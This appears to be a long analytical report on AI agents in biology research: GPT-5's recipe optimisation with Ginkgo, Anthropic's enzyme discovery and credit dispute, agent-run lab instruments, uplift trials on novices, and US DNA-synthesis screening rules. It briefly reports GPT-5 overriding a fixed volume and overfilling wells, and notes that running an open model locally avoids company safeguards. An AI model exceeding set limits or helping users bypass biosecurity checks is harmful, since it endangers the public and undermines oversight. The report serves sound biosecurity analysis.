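OpenAI attributes all 36,000 recipes, on 580 plates, to the six rounds, but in the paper those rounds add up to 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. The main text doesn't explain what was on the other 100 plates.

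### Where the 40 percent saving came from

The best previous recipe, from Olsen and colleagues, made the protein for $698 a gram. GPT-5's cheapest recipe made it for $422 and yielded 27 percent more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues used the same ingredient prices as the earlier paper, so the difference in cost doesn't come from cheaper suppliers.

Part of the cost reduction probably comes from decisions people made. Lysate and DNA account for more than 90 percent of the cost. The new reactions contained 25 percent lysate, compared with 30 percent in the older recipe, and about 40 percent less DNA. The robots dispensed both in fixed amounts, following a procedure Ginkgo's staff wrote, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose those amounts.

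A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that using less lysate and DNA accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the saving, the higher yield for about as much, and cheaper chemicals for only about a tenth. GPT-5 found recipes that made more protein from less lysate, which is impressive, although Ginkgo's improvements to the lysate may have helped.

The $422 figure also comes from tubes that people filled by hand. The team retested the most promising recipes in 2-millilitre tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture, and the cheapest recipe yielded about ten times as much protein there as in the robots' plates. Another of GPT-5's recipes, which cost $430 a gram in tubes, may be more useful to an automated laboratory because it yielded nearly three times as much in plates as the older recipe. However, its measured yield in plates varied widely, and the older recipe's yield in plates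 is only an estimate.

Smith and colleagues took the older recipe's results from the published paper and do not report running that recipe themselves. Lysate varies between laboratories, so a side-by-side test would have been more convincing. They also do not compare GPT-5 with simpler software, although other researchers have used machine learning on this problem for years. A conventional optimisation program with the same robots and number of attempts might have done as well.

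The saving may not apply to other proteins either. When the team tried one of the recipes on 12 other proteins, six formed in large enough amounts to see with a standard laboratory test, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations. Ginkgo is already selling the improved mixture, according to its press release on ManufacturingTomorrow, so both companies had a commercial interest in a good result.

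### Mistakes, and the people behind the robots

Smith and colleagues found serious flaws in only two of the 480 plates. On one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume to make room for more chemicals and overfilled the wells. The team then tightened the validation program. On the other, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so the wells received little besides two sugars and produced no protein.

This error rate of less than 1 percent covers only plates that the robots ran, not designs that failed validation. The team expected some to fail, so it asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed. Smaller mistakes could also have gone unnoticed, since a recipe with slightly too little of one ingredient would look like any other bad recipe. The loop still offers some protection that a dry-lab analysis lacks. If GPT-5 misread the data from one round, its next recipes would probably do badly when measured.

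In the first three rounds, the team also had another language model act as principal investigator and score GPT-5's designs. The best recipes came from both high- and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without scoring. These results are a reason for caution about LabClaw's peer-review skill.

According to Smith and colleagues, people mainly prepared the materials and loaded and unloaded the machines. But Ginkgo's staff also wrote the robots' procedures, fixed the stock solutions, improved the lysate and retested the best recipes. The paper has 52 authors, 46 of them at Ginkgo. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory work still involves practical details that need experienced operators.

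### Endy's warning and the laboratories' answers

The Ginkgo study shows how untrained people might run experiments with AI, which Drew Endy warned about on NPR. Ginkgo had already built the knowledge of how to operate a centrifuge or a dispenser into its procedures, so GPT-5 didn't need it, and a customer wouldn't either. But the study doesn't test Endy's warning, because experts were involved at every stage. Trials with untrained people are better evidence.

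The customer would still have to stay within the laboratory's limits. GPT-5 could only vary the amounts of chemicals on a list. It could not choose a different protein or write its own instructions for the robots. Smith and colleagues set these limits so that GPT-5 would explore recipes instead of debugging robots, but they are also a useful safety measure. A laboratory that let an agent write its own procedures would need some other way to decide which experiments to refuse. The validation program can't do that, because it only checks whether an experiment will run.

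The companies offer partial answers to Endy's concern. OpenAI wrote that its results "may have implications for biosecurity", which it assesses under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Emerald Cloud Lab vets users and experiments. In a statement SynBioBeta published, one of Ginkgo's founders emphasised the benefits, arguing that cheaper ingredients lead to more scientific progress per dollar.

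Reviewing each experiment protects better against the untrained user Endy described than checking the customer's identity, which does not show whether the customer understands the experiment. But review becomes harder when an agent proposes thousands of experiments. Ginkgo could reasonably approve all of OpenAI's experiments at once because they used the same harmless protein. A customer whose agent changed the protein in every round would need much closer review.

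### Anthropic's laboratory and the enzyme finding

At Anthropic, AI agents looked for something worth studying, and people did all the laboratory work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced a research group the company had formed in the spring. The group wants to know whether general AI models can speed up discoveries like CRISPR, which scientists noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA in bacteria and later developed into a tool for editing genes.

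About 950 agents analysed more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). One agent spotted a series of repeats in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. It did so "by eye", according to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026). This apparently means that it noticed them in the sequence itself, without a program built to find repeats. The repeats accompany a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and Anthropic named the combination ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases".

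Scientists in Anthropic's laboratory then began to test ART but have not yet learned what it does. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the technical report, in which the scientists say that they "have not shown that the RT is active" and that its benefit to the virus is unknown. So far, the resemblance to CRISPR is only in how the DNA is laid out. Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, who helped develop CRISPR gene editing, read the report and called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

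Anthropic's descriptions of how much Claude did are slightly inconsistent. According to the announcement, the scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". According to the technical report, which is more precise, the agents carried out the search without human intervention and delivered written reports to human reviewers. In the later analysis, the scientists gave directions and Claude wrote and ran the code.

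The reviewers also contributed to the discovery by deciding that the repeats deserved months of a laboratory's time. To judge how good the agents were at finding promising leads, a reader would need to know how many other leads they reported and how many of those proved worthless.

Anthropic said the laboratory works only at biosafety levels 1 and 2, the lower two of four, and does not handle pathogens that can infect humans. Bot Mutiny noted, however, that the company did not mention a biosafety committee or an outside audit. The technical report has six authors, all affiliated with Anthropic.

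Anthropic has also reported that Claude helped its scientists at each step of obtaining what the company calls the first 3D structure of a vault particle from prokaryotic cells, which have no nucleus. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* described a test in which Claude designed proteins to stick to 15 chosen targets, and outside companies made and tested the proteins. More than 20 percent of the designs worked, but the success rate ranged from 90 percent for some targets to zero for others. One set of targets came from Adaptyv Bio, the cloud laboratory that LabClaw's Adaptyv skill covers.

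### The dispute over novelty and credit

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team found them in 2022 in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages and nicknamed them "jumbotrons", but had not published the work.

Mestre's team had also been using Claude and sharing its research with it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times story. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reported that Mestre believed the team had given Claude important findings and suspected that Anthropic had benefited from them. Martínez Ron's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (2026) reported that Mestre now plans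 to stop using Claude and advises others to look for alternatives.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system, though it acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase itself. Amodei added that a Stanford team had previously found a somewhat similar system. The company also said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

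Both accounts could be true. If Mestre's team recognised the repeats more than a year before the announcement, as Mestre says, Claude was not the first to notice them, but Anthropic could still be the first to describe them publicly. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems", so several groups may have found the same pattern independently while searching the same kinds of viral DNA.

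Mestre's more serious suspicion is that Claude learned about the enzymes from the team's conversations. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic's denial is specific, but outsiders can't check it because they can't inspect Claude's training data. An independent auditor could search the data for the team's unpublished findings, and the agents' logs might show what led them to the repeats. Either would be more informative than further statements from the two sides.

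The dispute also matters to laboratories that use LabClaw. The skills are stored on the user's computer, but an agent that runs on a commercial model sends the model's provider the data it needs to process, which may include unpublished sequences. A researcher worried about this could check the provider's terms on training with customer data, or use a local model, which may be less capable.

### How autonomous were the two projects?

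| Project | Who set the goal | Who planned the steps | Who did the physical work | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | OpenAI and Ginkgo | GPT-5 chose the recipes, Ginkgo's staff wrote the procedures | Robots, with people preparing and loading materials | Validation program, GPT-5 and staff |
| Claude's search for enzymes | Anthropic's scientists, in broad terms | Claude agents | Earlier researchers, who had collected the sequences | Agents, then human reviewers |
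| Follow-up on ART | Anthropic's scientists | Scientists, with Claude writing the code | Scientists | Scientists |

Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, described Claude's work as a major advance because the AI made the discovery mostly on its own. The search gave Claude's agents unusual freedom because they had to decide what was interesting, whereas GPT-5 had a numerical goal, lowering the cost per gram.

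The decisions of Anthropic's models are also harder to judge than those of OpenAI's model. Ginkgo's robots could show within about a day whether a recipe worked. Anthropic may need years to find out whether ART is useful, and Amodei has said that it may have no use in biotechnology. An agent free to choose its own question will often choose one that nobody can answer quickly, so its supervisors have less evidence when they decide whether to trust it.

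### Agents that operate instruments

Amodei has said that Claude may one day run laboratory equipment itself, "but we aren't doing that today". Other laboratories have already started doing this, using Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard. Forlini (2026) described the standard's August release in Fortune as the company's first move into "physical AI".

Laboratory instruments from different manufacturers rarely work together, and specialists can spend months connecting them. Anthropic says its standard reduces this to hours or minutes. Each instrument gets a driver, a piece of software that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" into the machine's language. The driver also produces a file for the agent that lists what the machine can measure, what the agent may adjust and which safety limits apply.

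Some of this information comes from the laboratory's staff, who can type it in ordinary language or answer questions from an agent. For example, they might enter the weight of a robotic arm, which the agent needs in order to move the arm safely but can't find in the code.

The agent can then direct several machines at once. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras, and the researchers finished a type of dose-response experiment about three times faster than before. At the University of Washington, an agent monitored a machine copying DNA and stopped it at the right moment. These examples come from Anthropic and its partners, who chose what to report and gave no error rate for most of them.

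For long or fast jobs, the agent can write a script that runs the machines without it. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see where the beam moved, and repeated this until it understood the setup. It then wrote a program that aligned the laser with a single command. Such a program does the same thing every time, so people can inspect and test it more easily than an agent that makes new decisions at each step. But the program might not react to a spill that an agent would have noticed.

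Agents also misunderstand physical problems. At the drug company Genentech, protein samples foamed and caused errors, and researchers had to guide Claude to recognize a physical fault rather than a software bug. Repeatedly rewriting code in response to foam mostly wastes time, but the same mistake with a hot or fragile sample could ruin the experiment or damage the equipment.

Anthropic's main safety measures are the limits in each driver and the restricted release. The limits should help prevent accidents. If a laboratory sets a maximum temperature for an incubator, the driver can block a command to exceed it, whatever the agent intended. This is a stronger safeguard than a warning in a LabClaw skill, which the agent can ignore. Anthropic is also drawing up a plan for physical safety and promises to publish what it learns from the preview.

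However, the limits depend on the information in the driver, so a laboratory that describes its equipment carelessly may get little protection. They also restrict how machines operate, not the purpose of an experiment, so an agent could stay within every limit on temperature, speed and volume while doing work that no biosafety officer would approve. Anthropic says it is strengthening its policies and enforcement against misuse, but it has not yet explained how this will work for physical equipment.

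### Controlled access and a library anyone can install

Anthropic chooses who can join the preview of its hardware standard from a waitlist. Like OpenAI, it can refuse to answer a question or close a customer's account. LabClaw's makers have no such control, and they can't take back a skill that someone has already downloaded.

Safeguards can hinder honest researchers. In June 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, was sending some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, as a safeguard. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quoted a critic who joked that Fable 5 became less intelligent when asked for help with AI for Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic said the model handled 95 percent of cases without switching and that the company was working to reduce false alarms. The other 5 percent could still be a nuisance to biologists if their ordinary questions triggered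 the safeguard more often than other people's.

Many LabClaw users are subject to the same controls, because LabClaw doesn't include a model. Someone who uses it with Claude gets Claude's safeguards. But someone who downloads an open model and runs it on a private computer avoids them, and no company sees the requests. If that person then tries a physical experiment, the remaining checks are those made by the laboratories, equipment suppliers and DNA makers whose help the experiment requires.

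Openness also has safety advantages. Outsiders found the problem with access keys in LabClaw's search skills because they could read the files. Smith and colleagues released their validation program, so other laboratories can examine and improve it. Nobody outside Anthropic can examine its laboratory or safeguards in the same way, and OpenAI assesses the biological risks of its own models. Companies can restrict access to a model while letting independent experts inspect how they use it, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described such an inspection for these projects.

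The difference between the two approaches will shrink when Anthropic makes the hardware standard open source. The standard already works with other companies' models and with any program for running agents. After the release, a laboratory could connect its robots to an OpenClaw agent equipped with LabClaw, without applying to Anthropic or using Claude. The limits in the drivers would still protect the machines, but the laboratory itself would have to decide which experiments the agent could run.

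## Trials of how far AI helps untrained people with biology

The best test of Drew Endy's warning that AI could let untrained people run experiments is to give such people a laboratory and see how they do. Two studies from February 2026 compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. In one, the novices with AI solved biology problems on a computer far more accurately, but in the other, which took place in a laboratory, they were no more likely to finish the main tasks.

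### How a trial measures uplift

Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. They assign people to the two groups at random so that neither group is likely to start with more ability. Suppose 100 people who have never baked try to make sourdough. If 30 of the 50 with a chatbot succeed, and 20 of the 50 with only the internet do, the chatbot group is 1.5 times as likely to succeed. A ratio of 1 would mean no uplift.

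Some people succeed or fail by luck, so researchers also give a range of ratios that fit the data. The range is wide when few people succeed, because one or two more successes would change the ratio a lot.

Before these trials, most of the evidence came from test questions put to AI models. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in early 2025 one OpenAI model outscored 94 percent of specialists on troubleshooting questions in their own areas. But that result did not show whether a novice could use such a model to do wet-lab work they couldn't otherwise do.

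### The wet-lab trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran the largest wet-lab trial so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people took part over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

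The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use search engines, textbooks and videos, but the team blocked their access to AI tools. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in.

The five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells, and together they modelled skills that someone could also use to do harm. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

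The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but the uncertainty range runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The trial was so imprecise because the tasks proved much harder than expected. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Those surveyed predicted 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about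 a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked across four of the tasks. In an analysis added later, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

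So AI probably helped people get started and get further, but the trial does not show that it helped them finish. The results make a very large effect unlikely for the models available that summer, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

### The study of computer-based tasks

The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), came from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. It gave two groups of novices biology problems from eight collections. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each. The AI users could consult several models from 2025, including Gemini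 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to just over 17 percent with it. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI, which is a large improvement, although the novices still got most answers wrong.

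Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that experts had taken. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study aimed to give novices ample time. Much of the evidence comes from the ten people who answered the written questions, and some participants had tested language models before, which most novices have not.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one test, the best model scored 49 percent, while novices using AI averaged 25 percent. Some of these novices may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. AI users were also overconfident, averaging about 45 percent accuracy when they said they were completely confident.

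About 90 percent of the AI users gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be lowering a historic barrier to biological weapons, which they describe as specialised expertise and tacit knowledge (know-how gained through practice). Their results support the claim about expertise better than the claim about tacit knowledge, because nobody in the study handled a sample. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how the results carry over to a wet lab.

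### Why good answers were not enough at the bench

Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may need AI that can demonstrate laboratory skills as well as explain them, for example through augmented reality, and cite the LabOS paper.

Test questions also tend to be tidier than experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that routine laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests based on figures in published papers may miss these problems, since scientists usually publish their clearest images.

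A novice may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells.

The AI users had reason for their doubts, because the models made serious mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It focuses on a task in which participants had to choose the right materials, using only a computer, before starting the bench work.

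The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) finished the task, so a lack of practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many had requested several materials, including wrong ones. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 people who requested anything used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four others chose an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent.

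Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people had received correct advice and succeeded at the 41 percent rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But the trial's result clearly reflects its models' faults as well as the difficulty of laboratory work.

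Once the advice is correct, the remaining protection depends on how long bench skills take to learn. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, give these estimates:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
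| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues, writing for SecureBio, argue that the simplest forms of misuse would need only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on inexperience for its security. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, a task the team had expected to be difficult. But about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory. Someone working alone would also have to obtain the equipment and materials and combine steps that the trial kept separate.

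### Newer models and the shortage of new trials

The trial's results came out six months after it ended, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" to make a known weapon, but did not think it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company is somewhat uncertain about this judgement, and allows only people and organisations it has vetted to use Mythos 5.1. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, has stricter safeguards.

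This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, but the company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to restrict sales. The Active Site trial can't be used to refute the assessment, because its models were more than a year older than the product Anthropic assessed.

Few new trials have appeared. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small one in which novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Plans written with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 and those written with Beam averaged 0.4, but one outlier had a large influence. Reflection concluded only that neither model materially helps novices.

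Even that conclusion goes too far, because a small trial that finds no clear effect cannot show that there is none. The participants also had to rely entirely on their assigned model, so the trial compared two AI models, not AI with ordinary resources. Reflection says that its own wet-lab trials are at an early stage.

OpenAI now uses simulation for some of its testing. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that an outside group measured how much of a simulated wet-lab workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. Such a test is faster than a trial with people and can keep up with new models, but it cannot show whether a novice would make physical mistakes, such as spilling the sample.

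No wet-lab trial with 2026 models seems to have been published by December. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends running one about every six months. Luca Righetti, who wrote it and was a senior author of the Active Site trial, says the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials, not the cost. Righetti also says nobody yet knows whether the trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects outside the study.

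### People who already have some training

Experts may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, suggests that how much AI helps may depend on what users already know, and that experts could use it to work in neighbouring fields. A biologist who can handle cells but can't analyse genetic data would need help only with the analysis, which is the part AI does best.

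An experienced biologist could also correct the AI. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, gave five agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked each what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41 percent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. However, one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably wouldn't know what to say.

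Reports of actual misuse also involve trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists had used Claude for worrying research. These cases show that a study of novices leaves out an important group. They are a poor guide to who misuses AI, though, because there are only five, Anthropic chose to publish them, and scientists are more likely than other people to ask about biology.

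As of mid-2026, no published wet-lab trial had measured how much AI helps experts, and that still seems to be the case. The Ginkgo experiments paired experts with GPT-5 but had no group of experts working without it. Trials with experts are harder to run because suitable people are scarce and the tasks must be too difficult for them to do easily alone. GovAI recommends that researchers start piloting trial designs now.

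### GovAI's argument about coding agents

Biosecurity researchers used to divide the risks of AI into two kinds. Chatbots might "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge they lacked. Specialist biological models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, might "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous things. The specialist models were hard to use, which kept most novices away from them.

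Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an article on GovAI's research blog, that agents are breaking down this division. An agent can install and run a specialist model for a user who doesn't know how, and can help an expert try many more designs. The article also warns that coding agents could make it easier to modify specialist models or build new ones, so developers should not assume that a safeguard will last just because removing it takes difficult programming.

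The authors support the argument with a small test run by one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology. They consider the actual risk from the test low because better models were already public. They acknowledge that measuring how much the agent helped would require a control group, so the test is evidence that the problem exists but doesn't show how large it is.

Getting good data may be a greater obstacle than programming. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train. Its training data took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. An agent that writes code quickly still can't supply measurements that nobody has made. The article treats the need for data as probably a strong obstacle, but allows that some narrow, harmful tasks might need little of it.

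### How far the argument applies to LabClaw

LabClaw fits the first part of GovAI's argument well, because many of its skills are for running specialist software that the user may never have heard of.

In the Active Site trial, AI seemed most useful for getting people past the early steps. In the Scale AI study, novices got less out of the models than the models could achieve alone. A LabClaw skill is partly a set of good instructions written in advance, so it could help a novice who doesn't know what to ask for. According to the September review, tools and instructions built around a model can also make it more capable than it is alone.

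GovAI's argument is mainly about the abilities of agents, and a LabClaw skill may add nothing if the model can already use the program. Modifying or building a specialist model depends even more on the agent's programming ability. A trial that compared LabClaw users with people using internet search would therefore overstate the library's own uplift, because the result would include everything the model can do without it.

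The strongest reason to think LabClaw adds little risk is that its skills document public tools. Removing the library would inconvenience its users but would not make the underlying software harder to get.

A tool that helps people find the right public information, recognise it and apply it could still provide uplift without revealing anything secret. In the Active Site trial, the internet group could look up almost anything, but only five of its 76 members completed the core tasks.

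A person would still need materials and practical skill. An agent with LabClaw might complete an analysis on a computer, but it can't keep cells alive or obtain supplies from a company that refuses to sell them. Righetti and colleagues recommend strengthening physical checkpoints for this reason, including oversight of cloud laboratories. LabClaw's skills for robots and cloud laboratories could eventually make practical skill less important for people with access to that equipment. Hong and colleagues caution that their results do not cover AI connected to laboratory automation.

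MIT Technology Review's Japanese article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives rise to biological weapons") reports that quite a few scientists consider existing protections sufficient, even with the more capable models.

Defenders can use the same tools. In a newsletter that Portside republished as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina wrote that AI is changing public health work and the systems that watch for outbreaks. An agent that can compare genetic sequences could help a small health department understand an outbreak without hiring a specialist. LabClaw's skills for literature searches and data analysis would suit this work. However, a health department may take months to approve new software, while an individual can install LabClaw with one message.

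LabClaw probably adds little to the risk from a novice, because most of the help comes from the model and laboratory work remains difficult. A trained person with a laboratory is less limited by practical skill, but is also more likely to know the software already. People in between, such as a capable laboratory worker who has never learned to program, might gain the most. Researchers could study this group safely by asking laboratory technicians to identify the cell types in a public dataset, giving half of them an agent with LabClaw and the other half the same agent without it.

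## Laws on screening DNA orders and their bearing on open research agents

An agent can design a protein in an afternoon, but testing the design usually means buying DNA that encodes it. DNA suppliers can therefore notice a dangerous project whatever software the customer used, and many already screen their orders voluntarily. In November 2026, the White House issued a policy that will make screening a condition of selling to federally funded laboratories. Two bills in Congress would require it more widely.

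### How synthesis screening works

A customer orders DNA by sending the provider its sequence as a string of letters. The provider's software compares the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The provider also checks that the customer is a real person or organisation with a legitimate use for the order.

Most orders should raise no concern and go straight to production. If the software flags one, a trained person reviews it. Some flags are false alarms, since harmless organisms share genes with dangerous relatives. Others are correct, but the order is legitimate, as when a vaccine laboratory needs part of the virus it is working on. The reviewer can ask about the project and its safety approval, and then accept the order, refuse it or report it.

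In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace the screening of DNA orders to 2002, when an experiment showed that gene synthesis could be misused. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s. Voluntary US government guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends verifying everyone who receives a sequence of concern and keeping a record of each transfer.

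Many biosecurity specialists like this checkpoint because physical material is easier to control than information. Anyone can copy a design file or a LabClaw skill, but only someone with the right chemicals and equipment can make DNA. The check works the same way whether the design came from a company's model, an open model on a private computer or a biologist working without AI. It does not affect researchers who only analyse data.

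In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio call synthetic DNA and RNA "an outstanding biotech governance chokepoint". Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

Screening addresses only deliberate misuse. Even against that, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers it necessary but only one of many measures. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Her comments appear in Wang Fang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"), a Chinese report based on a story in *Science*.

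### The new policy for federally funded laboratories

The White House published its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it. Laboratories with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the laboratory), only from approved companies, which the policy calls Adherent Suppliers. The requirements take effect in stages and will apply in full in October 2027.

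An earlier framework, from 2024, relied mainly on suppliers' statements that they were screening. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards for screening systems and verify that the systems meet them. Suppliers must use a verified system, check their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

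NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that a laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchasing.

Drew Endy, who had warned about untrained people running experiments with AI, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he also pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money to do it. Under the policy, NIST's duties depend on available funding.

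The policy's main limit is that it reaches companies through their federally funded customers. A supplier that sells only to private customers can ignore it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will apply the checks to all their customers, which would be simpler for a company with both kinds, but they are not required to. A future president could also weaken or withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

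### The bills in Congress

| Bill | Sponsors | Purpose | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741, Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Make screening mandatory for sales to US customers | Senate Commerce Committee, since January 2026 |
| H.R. 10197 | Members of both parties | Improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | House Energy and Commerce Committee, since August 2026 |
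| H.R. 3029, Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Representatives Andrea Salinas (Democrat) and Rich McCormick (Republican) | Have NIST research screening and develop standards, with no duty to screen | Passed the House in July 2026, then went to the Senate Commerce Committee |

The Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would cover anyone, including foreign companies, who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or equipment for making it, to people in the United States. Providers would have to screen orders against an official list and verify their customers' identity and legitimacy. The Commerce Department would have one year to write the detailed rules and would review them at least every two years.

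To enforce this, the government would audit providers and test them at random times with simulated suspicious orders. A provider that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem. After that, the Attorney General could sue, and a court could order the provider to comply and impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual or $750,000 on a company. The bill would also require the government to assess all of its biosafety and biosecurity oversight, which is spread across several agencies.

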